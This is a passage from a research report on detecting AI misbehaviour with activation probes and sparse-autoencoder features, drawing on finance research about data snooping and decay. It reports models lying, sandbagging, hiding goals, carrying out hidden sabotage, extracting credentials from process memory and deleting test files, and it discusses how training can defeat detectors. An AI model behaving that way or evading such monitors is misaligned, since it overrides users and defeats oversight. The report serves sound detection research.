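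Jayabahu trained a probe to predict the secret bit from the model's activations just before it answered, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe to predict either one uses the same inputs and labels and produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. No score on ally conversations, even new ones, can show whether the probe detects the true bit or the prescribed answer.

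With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Reversing the labels reverses every pair that goes into an AUROC, so the probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, until it lied to rivals every time. On rival conversations, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and so 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. Calling the ally-trained probe a truth probe could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The probe trained on both kinds also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not measure how much of the gain came from them.

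The ally-trained probe does not always follow the prescribed answer. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and on those models the probe predicted the truth with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

The clearest warning for a safety team comes from Jayabahu's test of two probes on Llama 3.1 8B, which was instructed to deceive rivals. One probe was fitted on the exact prompt under test and the other on a reference prompt. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations the first had an AUROC of 0.080 for identifying the truth and the second had 0.986. A perfect AUROC on roughly 150 held-out ally conversations is more than ten standard deviations above 0.5, so a correction for the number of trials would have barely lowered either score and would have passed both probes.

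In this artificial game, the model answers with one character and the prompt states the bit, so even the successful probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than a belief. When Jayabahu made the models infer the bit, none of them deceived reliably. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains the failures of deception probes reported by other researchers. However, the argument about identical labels does not depend on these experiments, and it applies equally to probes and to features picked from a library.

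### Partial overlap between the behaviour and a quirk

In a misbehaviour data set, misbehaviour can easily coincide with some other property of the scenarios. When Claude Mythos Preview emptied files it could not delete, the training scenario lacked a tool. If a team collected all its bad transcripts from scenarios with a missing tool and all its harmless ones from scenarios with every tool present, the labels "misbehaved" and "lacked a tool" would apply to exactly the same transcripts.

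Partial overlap between misbehaviour and another property of the scenarios is more likely, and a search tends to select features that track that other property. Suppose that 90 of 100 bad transcripts and 10 of 100 harmless ones come from scenarios with a missing tool. A feature that is active exactly when a tool is missing has an AUROC of (1 + 0.9 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.90. If the best feature for misbehaviour itself has a true AUROC of 0.85, the search will usually rank the missing-tool feature higher. Adding more transcripts from the same mix makes this ranking more certain.

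If the team suspects the missing tool, it can compute one AUROC among the transcripts with a missing tool and another among the rest, then average the two. The missing-tool feature is constant within each group, so its average falls to 0.5. But both groups are unbalanced, with 90 bad and 10 harmless transcripts in one and 10 bad and 90 harmless in the other, so the average is noisier. By the Mann–Whitney formula, its standard deviation for a useless feature is about 0.068, compared with 0.041 for a single AUROC on all 200 transcripts. About 36 bad and 36 harmless transcripts would give the same standard deviation. With the averaged score, the best of 32,768 useless features would be expected to reach about 0.78 instead of 0.67.

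With complete overlap, neither group contains both kinds of transcript, so the team can't compare them within a group. It has to produce new transcripts in which models with a missing tool ask the user for help and models with every tool misbehave. Thinking of the missing tool as a possible explanation is harder than producing these transcripts. Contrastive pairs are meant to prevent such overlaps, but they can introduce others. If the pipeline that writes the pairs tends to make the deceptive text longer or more dramatic, a feature for length or drama will separate the deceptive texts from their counterparts.

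### Scores and the effects of changing a feature

After finding a feature, researchers often change it. They can add the feature's direction to the model's activations (steering) or set the feature to zero (ablation). Guo and colleagues, whose Turkey example showed a top-ranked feature with almost no effect, also explain why a feature's score may not match its effect.

Let H be the model's activations and F(H) an output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. If an edit changes the activations by Δ(H), its effect on the output is approximately

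α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

where the gradient ∇F gives the change in output per unit change in each activation. An AUROC or a correlation doesn't use the gradient. It depends only on activations and outputs that occurred together on real text.

In Guo and colleagues' simplest example, two activations are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first activation has a slope of 1, which suggests that changing it would change the output. But changing the first activation alone has no effect. Features in a library are often correlated in this way, so a search may pick a feature that has no effect on the output instead of the one that does.

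Their general proof extends this idea by adding to any output function a term that is zero at every activation in the data but slopes in a direction in which the data never vary. Every score stays the same, but the effect of an edit in that direction can take any value. Scores alone therefore cannot determine that effect, or even its sign. The gradient can, at least for small edits, and anyone with access to the model's weights can compute it.

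Guo and colleagues tested this on SAE features from four models, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple subtraction. They ablated single features and checked whether the answer became more or less likely. Predictions from gradients got the direction right in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a probe on the feature's activity.

Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss, so a score below 50% does not show that probes are worse than a coin toss. Their probe read only the last token of the prompt and therefore predicted no effect for any feature that was active only earlier. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no effect for about a third of the ablations, even though the gradient predicted a noticeable one. On Llama 3.1 8B that share was only 4%, and the probe was still right only 35% of the time,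 but these figures come from only 23 pairs of feature and task.

The gradient predicted the effects of small edits well, but it was badly wrong for most features when Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's highest observed activation. They consider scores a good way to find candidates, but think claims about an intervention should rest on evidence from that intervention. None of their tasks involved misbehaviour.

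### The "unsafe and risky code" feature

In one episode of misbehaviour from Anthropic's experiments on Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to fix a bug and submit a signed change but lacked the signing credentials. When it reported this, the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" detected the misbehaviour very well on this one transcript, activating at intervals during the episode and peaking when the model suggested tools for reading the memory.

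Anthropic then reran the episode many times while steering with this feature. Amplifying it suppressed the search for credentials, often because the model described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Steering in the negative direction also suppressed the search, but in this case the model never considered looking in memory and went on with the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misbehaviour more common and stronger amplification made it rarer.

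Anthropic explains this by proposing that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, so a little amplification evokes the idea of the act and a lot triggers refusal. As support, it reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But the similarity was weak, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical directions.

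Searching another process's memory for tokens is an unusual plan, and almost any disturbance might stop the model from carrying it out. A comparison with random directions would show how much of the drop under negative steering is due to disturbance. Anthropic made such a comparison when it steered against evaluation awareness, using directions from harmless pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. It reports none for this feature. Disturbance would explain the drop more easily than it would explain the refusals under positive steering, because the refusals match the feature's label.

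Scores and steering sometimes agree. Anthropic also studied destructive actions, such as the model deleting files without being asked. Directions for calm, positive emotions were more active just before these actions than before the model paused to think, and steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the actions more common. Few people would have predicted this from the labels, and a team searching for features named after danger would have missed these directions.

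### Whether a detector needs causal evidence

A detector only has to be active when the model misbehaves and inactive when it doesn't. A fever helps a doctor detect an infection even though it didn't cause the infection. Similarly, a feature that represents the model's recognition that its code is unsafe can be a good detector, even if amplifying it makes the model behave better. A rule that accepted only features whose amplification increases misbehaviour would exclude it.

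Steering and ablation rarely show that a model needs a certain feature to misbehave. Such evidence might help predict which detectors will last, because a necessary feature should still be active in new situations, whereas a by-product might disappear. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses overdetermination, in which several internal pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour. An ablation may then change nothing because another pathway compensates, and a feature that does have an effect may belong to only one of several pathways. Causal results can also go out of date, as Anthropic found that steering with the same feature often had a different effect at different stages of post-training.

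Causal evidence does not replace better data. The missing tool in the file-deletion episode contributed to the workaround, so ablating a missing-tool feature might well have changed the model's behaviour. The feature could therefore pass a causal test and still be useless for detecting misbehaviour when every tool is present. For an alarm, transcripts in which the behaviour occurs without the suspected quirk, or the quirk without the behaviour, are more useful than a steering experiment.

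A team that wants to do more than raise an alarm needs further evidence. If it plans to prevent misbehaviour by suppressing the feature, it needs to test that suppression at the strength it intends to use. A flag is also not enough to support a claim about the model's motives. In the credentials episode, Anthropic concluded that the features indicated some awareness that the actions might be unsafe, but gave no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong. Training a model not to trigger a detector changes the model, so the detector's earlier record becomes weak evidence of how well it works. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found by monitoring features, but it never used the activations directly as a training signal.

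### Whether economic theory helped investors

Harvey and colleagues favour a lower hurdle for factors based on a theory. The equivalent for detectors would be a lower hurdle for features whose labels make sense.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested the belief behind this rule in finance. They mechanically built 29,315 ratios from 242 variables, nearly all accounting items, by dividing one variable by another or dividing one variable's yearly change by another's earlier value. They matched each of 173 published predictors with the ratios that had t-statistics above 2.0 in the predictor's original sample period. They then rescaled the trading strategies based on these predictors and ratios to earn 1% a month in that period, and compared their later returns.

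The published predictors kept about 52% of their returns and the mined ratios about 50%. For a strategy that had earned 1% a month, peer review added about 0.02 percentage points a month. Predictors that the original papers explained as a reward for risk did no better than mined ratios and, if anything, worse. The same was true of predictors based on a formal mathematical model, though there were few of these. Mining also found many of the same ideas. In data from 1963 to 1980, the 20 strongest groups of ratios all belonged to themes, such as corporate investment and share issuance, that academics wrote about, in some cases decades later.

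This is strong evidence against giving a factor credit for its theory, at least for research published between 1973 and 2016, the period Chen and colleagues cover. It is weaker evidence about feature labels. Accounting ratios are unusually rich in lasting predictors, and even a crude search with a threshold of 2.0 finds many of them, so there are few lucky results for a theory to help exclude. If only 50 features in a library of 32,768 track misbehaviour, there are far more lucky results, and any independent information about which features really track it could be valuable.

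### The difference between choosing by label and explaining by label

A label's value depends mostly on when the team reads it. In the example with 50 real features among 32,768, a feature that scored 3 standard deviations above 0.5 had only an 8% chance of being real. Suppose the team marks 200 features whose labels relate to misbehaviour before computing any scores, and 25 of the 50 real features are among them. A marked feature with the same score then has about a 90% chance of being real, while an unmarked one has about 4%. If the marked features are no more likely to be real than the others, the chance stays at 8%. A team that searches only the 200 can also correct for 200 features instead of 32,768, which lowers the best AUROC expected by luck from 0.67 to 0.61.

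A label is much weaker evidence if the team reads it only after the feature has scored highest. Suppose a reader would find the labels of 90% of real features plausible, but those of only 5% of useless features. A plausible label would then raise the 8% chance that the feature is real to about 62%. But a reader who already knows that the feature scored highest may look harder for a connection between its label and the misbehaviour. If that reader can find one for half of the useless features, the 8% rises to only about 14%.

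In the credentials episode, Anthropic saw features for persisting after failure, for fallback methods and for changing approach, as well as one that activates on phrases like "jackpot". If any of these ranked first in a search, a team could convincingly explain it as a sign of misbehaviour. But persistence and fallback methods are also part of ordinary good engineering, so detectors built on them would probably flag a lot of honest work.

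A label can also be right about the subject but misleading about the model's attitude to it. A "policy violation" feature activated while the model worked around the blocked permissions flag, which could suggest that the model knew it was doing wrong. But when Anthropic translated the activations into short descriptions, these suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as a sign that the model was getting round a check, but not that it believed doing so was wrong.

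Choosing by label can also fail because the library may not contain the concept. In an episode where the model deleted a test file, the translated descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. It suspects the SAE was too small to have learned one.

### Choosing components by their descriptions

The best evidence that descriptions can help comes from deception probes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on a data set in which Llama 3.1 8B role-played deceptive and honest characters, then tested it on three others. Two involved insider trading and one involved sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can). They worked with the 100 largest principal components of the model's activations on the role-playing data, rather than SAE features.

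For each component, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring examples, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it should carry over to other settings. No component was rated above 6. Yoo and Skapars ran the rating twice, kept the 19 components that got a 6 both times, and trained a new probe on those alone. They used no data from the three test sets to choose the components.

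| Test set | Probe on all activations | Probe on the 19 chosen components | Best subset found with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The search behind the last column used test-set labels to pick components, so its scores are an upper bound and can't be compared fairly with the other methods. On the third test set, the original probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, and nearly every way of choosing components did about as well. The evidence is therefore one large improvement and one small one, on one model with one training set.

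Two comparisons make the larger improvement more convincing. A probe trained on the 19 components with the most variance did much worse, so using fewer components was not enough. A probe trained on the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did no better than one trained on all the activations. The components that looked most useful on the training data were therefore not the ones that transferred, and the descriptions contained information that the training scores lacked.

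Yoo and Skapars also found that five components appeared in the best subsets for more than one test set, and that three of these five were among the 19. This check is weaker than it looks, because a random choice of 19 from 100 would include at least three of the five about 5% of the time. They also did not ablate the components to test whether the descriptions were correct.

These results are compatible with those from finance, because the descriptions were used for a different problem. Chen and colleagues asked whether a theory helps to identify returns that will last. Yoo and Skapars's probe had picked up features of a role-playing data set, and a description such as "one kind of fictional setting against another" is a good reason to distrust a component, even one that scores well. Descriptions therefore seem more useful for exposing quirks of the data than for excusing a large number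 of trials.

A team could have a language model discard features whose labels describe a subject or a format, without showing it any scores. If the team then rewrites the instructions until the remaining features do well on its test set, each version of the instructions counts as another trial.

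## Why a chosen detector weakens on new data

A detector usually does worse on transcripts produced after the team chose its feature, whether the team chose it by score or by label. Finance researchers call this out-of-sample decay. The right response depends on the cause. If the original score was partly luck, the detector was never as good as it looked, and its real performance has not changed. If the new transcripts differ in kind, the team may need a different detector. If the model has changed in a way that stops the detector from firing, fewer alarms could mean that the detector is missing misbehaviour.

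### Stock returns before and after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) rebuilt 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 academic studies. They ran the usual backtest on most of these, buying the top fifth of stocks ranked by the predictor and selling short the bottom fifth. They then split each predictor's history into three periods.

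| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

The main estimates come from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own average in the original sample. Returns were 0.150 percentage points a month lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.337 points lower after publication. Relative to the average in-sample return of 0.582% a month, these are falls of 26% and 58%. The averages in the table give 31% and 55% because they count every predictor equally, however few months of data it has.

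Data snooping can inflate returns only in the sample that the researchers searched, so its effect should vanish when that sample ends. Few investors know about a predictor before publication, but some may have read a draft, and their trading would lower returns further. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper bound on the effect of data snooping. Publication can't change how lucky the original sample was, so they attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor and bought the underpriced stocks until little profit remained. This is a lower bound on the effect of trading, because some of the 26% may also come from trading.

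These bounds are imprecise estimates. The 0.150 has a standard error of 0.077, so a 95% interval for the first fall runs from 0% to 52%. The subtraction also assumes that nothing else about the market changed. When McLean and Pontiff removed every decline that the predictors shared in a given month, the two falls became 31% and 53%, which leaves 22 percentage points to attribute to publication.

Returns in the first 12 months after the sample were about the same as in the sample, then fell by more than 0.2 points a month. A fall due mainly to luck should appear at once, but McLean and Pontiff warn that such short periods have little statistical power, so the delay may be noise.

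Their evidence that trading weakened the predictors is better, because it consists of changes that luck in the original samples does not explain. After publication, short sellers shifted towards the stocks that were overpriced according to the predictor. The gap in short interest (the share of a company's stock that investors have sold short) between those stocks and the ones to buy rose from 0.14 to about 0.46 percentage points. Predictors built on stocks that are expensive to trade kept more of their returns. The returns of published predictors also began to move together, and almost stopped moving with those of unpublished ones.

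McLean and Pontiff also found that returns fell more for predictors with higher original returns, both before and after publication. Each extra percentage point of original return went with an extra fall of 0.53 points before publication and 0.55 after it. Investors chasing the most profitable predictors would produce this pattern after publication, but the winner's curse would produce it in both periods, even if nobody traded on the predictors.

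### Which strategies decay most

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, looked for early signs that investment strategies would decay. They rebuilt 72 factors, kept the 60 with an original Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3, and found that the ratio fell by about 43% after publication.

Publication year explained 30% of the variation in decay between factors, and each later year added about 5 percentage points to the decay. This fits both explanations, since later researchers may have searched harder and later investors may have traded sooner. Measures of overfitting explained another 15%. One was the number of operations needed to compute the factor. The others tested how much the Sharpe ratio depended on a few observations, for example by leaving out a random tenth of the stocks 100 times. Measures of how easily investors could trade the factor added almost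 nothing, and the original t-statistic predicted decay only weakly.

Falck and colleagues' results conflict less with McLean and Pontiff's than they seem to. If trading cut every factor's return by a third, it would explain much of the average fall but none of the differences between factors.

Falck and colleagues also tested the American factors in other countries, where the Sharpe ratios were about 90% lower before adjusting for the number of stocks and 25% to 50% lower after. The adjustment matters because most foreign markets have fewer stocks, and a strategy that holds fewer stocks has more volatility for the same average return. In the simplest case, a market with a quarter as many stocks gives half the Sharpe ratio. Part of the unadjusted drop therefore occurred because the new test was harder for any strategy, and the same can happen when a detector is tested on new data.

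### Three causes of a detector's decay

A detector can weaken on new data for three reasons. Selection noise is the part of the original score that came from luck in the search. Distribution shift is a difference in kind between the transcripts used to build the detector and those it is later applied to. A response is a change in the model, or in the people using it, caused by the detector. McLean and Pontiff separated the effect of luck from the effect of trading by comparing periods, and a safety team can do something similar by changing one thing at a time. Applying their work to detectors is this report's own reasoning, and the scores below are invented.

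| Test | AUROC | Likely cause of the further fall |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts used in the search | 0.88 | |
| New scenarios of the same kind, same model | 0.80 | Selection noise |
| Other kinds of task, same model | 0.70 | Distribution shift |
| Those other tasks, after training the model against the detector | 0.60 | A response, or a side effect of training |

The test for the second row needs new scenarios, because rerunning the old ones would repeat the same luck. It also needs enough examples to distinguish a real fall from noise. With 100 examples of each kind, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a fall of 0.03 could be noise in the new sample. With 1,000 independent examples of each kind, the standard error is about 0.01.

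The last row alone doesn't show a response to the detector, because any further training changes a model's activations and can disturb a detector by accident. The team can check by training a second copy of the model on the same tasks without the detector. If the detector scores 0.66 on that copy, training in general explains 0.04 of the fall from 0.70, and training against the detector explains the other 0.06. If the detector instead becomes public, the team can't observe how users would have behaved otherwise. A sudden fall in its score on user transcripts, with no fall on the team's own tasks, would then suggest that some users have learned to avoid it.

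### Where the comparison with traders breaks down

An investment factor weakens through use because investors who trade on it move prices. Running a detector on a fixed model does not change the model, but developers and attackers can still undermine the detector. A developer might reward the model for not triggering it, or repeatedly discard versions of the model that do. An attacker who knows the detector might search for prompts that avoid it. A team that keeps the detector out of training and away from attackers therefore faces less of this risk than an investor does, though it still faces distribution shift.

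When traders compete away a factor's return, the mispricing has gone and the market works better, but when training removes a detector's signal, the misbehaviour may be continuing undetected. The team can't tell from the detector whether the misbehaviour has stopped, so it needs labels from another source, such as the files the model changed.

The safety team has one advantage over McLean and Pontiff, because it can save the old model and give the old and new versions the same tasks. McLean and Pontiff had to infer from averages what would have happened without publication.

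### Features and ordinary probes on harmful requests

Most of the published evidence on detectors concerns distribution shift. Researchers at Google DeepMind hoped that classifiers built on SAE features would generalise better under such shift than ordinary probes do. They reasoned that a probe trained on thousands of raw activation values can fit many accidental differences in its training data, while a classifier limited to a few meaningful features can fit fewer.

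Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on requests with harmful intent in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), using Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections. To make the test harder, they attached jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's refusals) to harmful prompts, with different jailbreaks in training and testing. They also added instructions that made harmful-looking prompts innocent, such as asking only for the text in capitals.

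Ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on the new collections, while the best single feature did worse. Classifiers using about five features or more were nearly perfect on fresh prompts of the original kind but lost more than ordinary probes on the new collections. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Luck in choosing the features can explain little of that loss, since it would also have lowered scores on the fresh prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

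The features also helped expose a formatting difference in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. The ordinary probe also benefited from this cleaning, so the comparison somewhat understates what the features contributed.

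The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment does not measure how well SAEs divide activations into concepts. Even a perfect set of features might not beat an ordinary probe on new data, because the ordinary probe may already find the right direction. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones the classifier may use. Yoo and Skapars came close to that test when they selected components by their descriptions, and it did help. Marks's objection concerns what can be concluded about SAEs from the result, so a team that only wants the better alarm for harmful requests should still have used the ordinary probe.

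### The comparison across 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a similar comparison on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. To simulate choosing a method without seeing the test data, they picked the method with the best validation score for each task, then recorded its score on a separate test set. They did this once with only ordinary methods and once with feature-based probes added. A feature-based probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score. They warn that choosing the best of many sparse autoencoders by test score could have created the illusion of an advantage.

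In a preliminary post on about 60 datasets, Kantamneni and Engels reported that feature-based probes won 27% of comparisons and called them a useful addition. They had chosen the SAE size that most often beat the ordinary methods on test data and used it throughout, which can inflate the winner's score. To keep the comparison fair, they also picked the best ordinary method by test score, so the net bias is unclear. They later added a note that the results of their full paper are "substantially more negative". The paper also used more datasets and stronger competitors, so its cleaner selection may not fully explain the difference.

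A weak baseline can also make a detector look better than it is. When Kantamneni and colleagues let feature-based probes use each feature's maximum over the whole text, the feature-based probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. Once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, that share fell to 8.7%.

The researchers tested distribution shift on eight tasks, each with 300 altered test examples, and performance often fell more for feature-based probes than for ordinary ones. In one case, a feature for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on unseen English text, so selection noise was negligible. On the same kind of text in French, it scored 0.64. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, they found that the feature was most active on the English version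 and inactive on the French one. A more accurate label would have been "the English words 'living room'". A misbehaviour detector could fail in the same way if the model switched languages or just used different words.

Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the question, argues in a post on detecting personal data that such evaluations involved little distribution shift and may underrate features. This is a reasonable criticism of most of the 113 tasks, but it doesn't explain the losses on Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted tasks or on Google DeepMind's new collections.

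### Features and activations for detecting lies

Lies are closer to the misbehaviour a safety team wants to catch. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. They compared probes on Gemma 2 27B's raw activations with probes on 131,072 SAE features from the same layer. The last column gives a rough ceiling, from a probe trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half. This probe reads the activations after a follow-up question instead of during the answer.

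| Kind of lie | Probe on activations | Probe on features | Probe trained on this kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a false identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers to dangerous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

Features brought no clear gain. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the small differences between the two middle columns may be due to chance. The gap between these columns and the last is much larger. For three of the four kinds of lie, the model's activations contained a usable signal that the transferred probe missed, which suggests distribution shift. For wrong answers to dangerous questions, even the ceiling was only 0.61, so most of the difficulty may come from the test itself.

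The score in the bottom row is worse than guessing. On another model, Mistral Small 3.1, the ordinary probe's AUROC for denials of dangerous knowledge was 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents plain fabrications and denials made for safety reasons in opposite ways. Another possibility is that the probe learned something that only accompanies fabrication, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Nobody had trained the model to evade the probe.

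### A fall to 0.376 after training

One widely quoted result seems to show that ordinary training can defeat a detector. Jayabahu attributes it to *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when its answer passes an automatic check. The reward never depended on the probe, but by Jayabahu's account the probe's mean AUROC outside its original domain fell to 0.376 across four models, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

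If that standard deviation describes the spread between the four models, their scores can't all be below 0.5 with this mean, so the probe still ranked lies above honest answers in at least one model. The standard error of the mean would be about 0.13, which puts 0.376 within one standard error of 0.5, the score for guessing. The figures would then show that the probe became unreliable after training, but not that it consistently ranked honest answers above lies.

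The fall looks more like a distribution shift from changing the model than like the third cause, a response to the detector, because the reward did not depend on the probe. A score below 0.5 is also weak evidence that a model has learned to hide anything, as Jayabahu's game showed. Jayabahu cites an almost identical score of 0.374, from Natarajan and colleagues (2026), for models that researchers had only prompted to deceive.

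Despite these doubts, a team can't assume that a detector validated before a round of training will work after it, even if the team kept the detector out of the reward. Direct pressure on the detector may weaken it more, depending on how it pools its readings. Jayabahu reports that Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that detectors reading single tokens were highly vulnerable to an adversary, while those using the maximum or a learned weighting over tokens held up.

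### A probe trained on 28 kinds of data

The best evidence that a detector can still work after a large shift in the data comes from *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, half containing a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. In most transcripts, the model answers a question such as whether its last response was accurate, and sometimes lies. The researchers balanced each family between lies and honest answers and controlled for length and number of messages, which removes some shortcuts that a probe might otherwise learn.

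The researchers then tested the probes on sabotage by AI agents. Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs it also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After every action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for. They filled in the agent's reply, once as "yes" and once as "no", and used the difference between the probe's two readings as the score. The probe had to distinguish actions taken once the sabotage had begun from earlier actions and from actions in honest runs.

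| Test | Best probe | Best monitor reading only the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 14 scenarios | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena, 628 main tasks | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The differences are small in AUROC but larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage actions than a monitor built on the large model Kimi K3. More training data kept helping, from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000. The probes cost far less to run than a large model that reads the whole transcript.

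The text monitors were not given the agent's system prompt, but the probes used the agent's activations, which can carry traces of everything the agent has read, including an instruction to sabotage. A probe that detected only this instruction would do well at separating sabotage runs from honest ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues limit this problem by counting the actions before the sabotage began as harmless, since the instruction was already present then. A stronger test would use a model that sabotages without instructions.

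One test used eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The denial could be the same whether or not it was true, so the text alone was no help. Probes trained on the same collection had AUROCs above 0.90 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two more, and 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. However, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied gave about the same median AUROC, 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes.

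### Training with a handful of bad examples

Few teams have thousands of real cases of misbehaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on between 1 and 10 positive examples to detect either spam emails or dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B. They compared balanced training sets with sets that added 1,750 negative examples for spam and 340 for dishonesty.

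The extra negative examples raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain almost disappeared. These averages cover only the five probe designs with the highest scores, which may inflate them. Adding one positive example written by a language model for each real one helped about as much as collecting twice as many real ones. Adding 10 or 20 for each real one made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the language model's style.

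The benefit of adding negative examples of one kind mostly disappeared on a different kind of spam, text messages. The AUROC rose by only 0.012 with few positive examples, and recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 0.031. The extra examples therefore seem to reduce noise more than they protect against distribution shift.

A handful of bad transcripts may be enough to train a probe by a method fixed beforehand, but it leaves too much noise to choose reliably among tens of thousands of features. With 10 bad transcripts and 1,750 harmless ones, the best of 32,768 useless features would still be expected to score about 0.85.

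### Whether broad data removes the search

Training a probe is also a search, through every possible direction in the model's activations. In a model with 4,096 activation values per token, a linear probe can almost always separate any 4,097 transcripts perfectly, whatever their labels. Its score on its own training data is therefore nearly worthless, so researchers routinely test it on other data. The remaining trials are then the different ways of training a probe, which number in the dozens instead of the thousands.

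Hollinsworth and colleagues tried four probe designs, with up to 32 combinations of training settings for each. They chose the settings using 5,000 held-out transcripts from their own collection, not the sabotage tests. But they reported the best design on each sabotage test and considered three wordings of the follow-up question, which makes 12 combinations of design and question. Luck from the number of trials is a minor concern here, because the best of 12 useless candidates would be expected to score about 1.6 standard deviations above 0.5, compared with 4.1 for the best of a library of 32,768.

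The choices can still matter a great deal. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a more specific question on BashArena than on SHADE-Arena because the vaguer one produced false alarms in BashArena's long transcripts. On SHADE-Arena, changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by as much as 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model and by up to 0.06 on the larger ones. Even 0.06 is six times the probe's lead over the best text monitor there. They also set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate on the same harmless actions that they used for the test, so the rate is 1% by construction and might be different on other data. The text monitors had the same advantage, so the comparison with them is still fair. The SHADE-Arena figure comes from 700 runs of only 14 scenarios, and the published intervals may be too narrow because they resample runs rather than scenarios.

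Keeping the number of trials small gives little protection under distribution shift, as the choice of layer shows. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests on Mistral, moving an ordinary probe from an early layer to a later one raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 for false identities, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 for wrong answers to dangerous questions. A team that tuned the layer on one kind of lie would have picked the worse layer for the other kind, even with unlimited data of the first kind. Hollinsworth and colleagues largely avoid this choice by having every probe read six layers spread through the model.

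Broad training data helps in a similar way, because the team doesn't have to guess which single kind of lie resembles future misbehaviour. But mixing several kinds of lie is not enough on its own. In Moustafa and colleagues' experiment, a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best training set for any of the four tests, and at the early layer it was the worst on average. Their mixture had 1,000 examples from one source, while the collection behind the sabotage results had more than 150,000 from 28 families. Choosing those families still meant guessing which falsehoods a future model is likely to tell. Nearly all the transcripts in that collection are artificial, and only 5.5% include the model's reasoning.

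## Testing a detector after the search

A team can hold back some transcripts before the search, choose the detector using the rest, and then score it on the held-out transcripts. Luck in the search can't inflate this score, however many features the team tried, because the team chose the detector without seeing those transcripts. Once the held-out transcripts influence any choice about the detector, their score can be inflated too. The strength of the score as evidence also depends on how much the held-out transcripts differ from the ones used in the search.

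### How a held-out set wears out

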